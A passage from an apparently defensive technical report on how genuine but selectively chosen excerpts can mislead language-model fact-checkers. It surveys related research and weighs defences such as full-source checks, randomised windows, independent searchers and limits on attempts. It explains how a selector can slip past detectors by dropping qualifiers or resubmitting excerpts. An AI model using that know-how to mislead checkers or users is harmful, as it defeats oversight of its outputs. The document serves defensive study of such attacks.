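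MontageLie probably understates the danger from a selector in one respect, because its events were ordered at random rather than arranged to pass a checker. It may overstate the danger in another, since GPT-4o-mini is an old and small model. The accounts are also generated prose, not exact excerpts. Still, the benchmark exposes a gap in the hospital's pipeline. The last program composes an answer from approved claims without the passages behind them, so it could put true claims in a false order. No check on single excerpts would catch this, so the finished answer needs its own check against the sources.

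More generally, two 2026 papers report that truthful fragments can lead language-model agents to false beliefs: *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues) and *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues).

### Research on altered and invented evidence

Most research on attacks against fact-checking systems concerns false or altered text. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 attacks: 38 change or invent the claim, 13 target the evidence, and 2 create new pairs of claims and evidence. The attacks on evidence mostly rewrite genuine passages or have a language model invent new ones. None uses an unaltered passage from a genuine source to support a claim that the source as a whole doesn't support.

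Two attacks are similar to choosing excerpts that pass a detector. One adds genuine but irrelevant search results, which makes the useful documents harder to find. The other removes sentences or phrases from the evidence to test whether a model recognises that what remains is insufficient. With this attack, the macro-F1 of a model based on BERT fell from about 87 to 60. Missing dates were the easiest omissions to detect, and missing adverbials (phrases that say how, where or under what conditions something happens) were the hardest. Detectors may therefore miss excerpts that mislead by dropping a qualifier, because many qualifiers are adverbials, such as "only in mild cases". Training on examples with omissions raised the score by up to 16.8 points.

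Liu and colleagues found defences against only 13 of the 53 attacks. Among the attacks on evidence, only the two described above had any. The survey left out research on entailment and general text classification, and doesn't cover experiments like the one by Perez and colleagues. It therefore shows a gap in the fact-checking literature, but it doesn't show that nobody has studied selection.

Comparing a text with an authentic copy is a defence against alterations, but it doesn't catch an exact excerpt that misleads. The survey also reports that fact-checking models are particularly vulnerable when they have no competing evidence. Someone who selects excerpts creates that situation by supplying evidence for only one side.

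### Defences against a selector

No published study seems to have tested a defence on exact excerpts chosen to get past a detector. Some defences have been tested on related tasks.

The most direct defence is to check every excerpt against the whole source, so that whoever chose the excerpt no longer controls how much context the checker receives. The MontageLie results, the nearest test with language models, show that access to the whole text is not enough if the model overlooks what matters. People benefited more clearly from having the full text. In Perez and colleagues' experiment, people who read the full passage answered 82.3% of the four-option questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for those who saw no passage.

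A defence that takes less computation is to vary the window size at random, so that a selector can't rely on a fixed limit. This appears to be untested. Suppose the detector picks one of three window sizes at random, and only the largest reaches the qualifier. A misleading excerpt then fails a third of the time instead of never. But if the selector can resubmit the excerpt with a new random window each time, the chance that the excerpt passes at least once in five attempts is 1 − (1/3)⁵, or more than 99%. The system should therefore store its first verdict and apply it to later submissions of the same or a nearly identical excerpt.

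An independent searcher, like the agent the GopherCite researchers proposed, looks for opposing passages that the selector left out. Perez and colleagues tested a similar approach. They used a separate program to select sentences supporting each possible answer, then showed readers the sentences from all the programs. Readers saw about a fifth of the passage. With the best-performing programs, they answered 73.2% of the four-option questions correctly, about nine-tenths of their accuracy with the full passage. When people selected a similar amount of text without favouring any answer, readers scored 73.5%. Competing one-sided selectors thus worked almost as well as a fair human selector, at least in short passages where every answer had its own program. A detector usually looks for a possible qualifier rather than support for a rival answer.

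The searcher could raise many weak objections, so a second model should check them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides the work this way to verify solutions to problems. One component proposes as many errors as it can, examining smaller parts of the solution as its budget grows, and another takes 16 votes on whether each proposed error is real. The method can also be added to existing verifiers. The paper reports no results for excerpts, but the two roles would suit a detector, with the searcher responsible for recall and the second model for limiting false alarms. The selector must not control either model.

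The fourth defence is to limit the number of attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied programs that generate code repeatedly until a solution passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes accept wrong code, more attempts cannot remove those errors, so accuracy has a ceiling regardless of computing power. When the researchers counted the harm from wrong solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

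The same reasoning applies to excerpts. The table compares a selector that submits only fair excerpts with one that has only misleading ones. It assumes a recall of 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and independent errors.

| Attempts allowed per claim | At least one fair excerpt passes (%) | At least one misleading excerpt passes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 | 99 | 19 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 27 |
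| 20 | Nearly 100 | 88 |

An honest selector gains almost nothing from attempts beyond the second, so allowing more mainly helps a dishonest one. Attempts have to be limited per claim, because a new excerpt for the same claim is another attempt. A limit works best on a pipeline's own retry loop, which the designer controls completely. It is much less effective against an outsider who can practise on a copy of the detector, or on a similar model, before submitting.

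Finally, the system could require the selector to disclose the strongest contrary passage in the source along with the excerpt. This adds little work for an honest selector that has already read the source. Disclosure also appears untested. The consultancies that Khan and colleagues ran suggest it would be weak alone, because judges struggled to tell whether a consultant was withholding evidence. A selector could disclose a trivial objection and withhold a serious one.

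An independent searcher would make disclosure easier to enforce. If it finds a much stronger objection than the one disclosed, the system can flag the excerpt and recheck the selector's other submissions. An honest disclosure may still be incomplete when the evidence is mixed. In the review where four of ten trials found faster recovery, disclosing one contrary trial would show that the results conflict, but not that most trials found no difference. For such sources, the selector should also have to report how many results support the excerpt's claim and how many don't.
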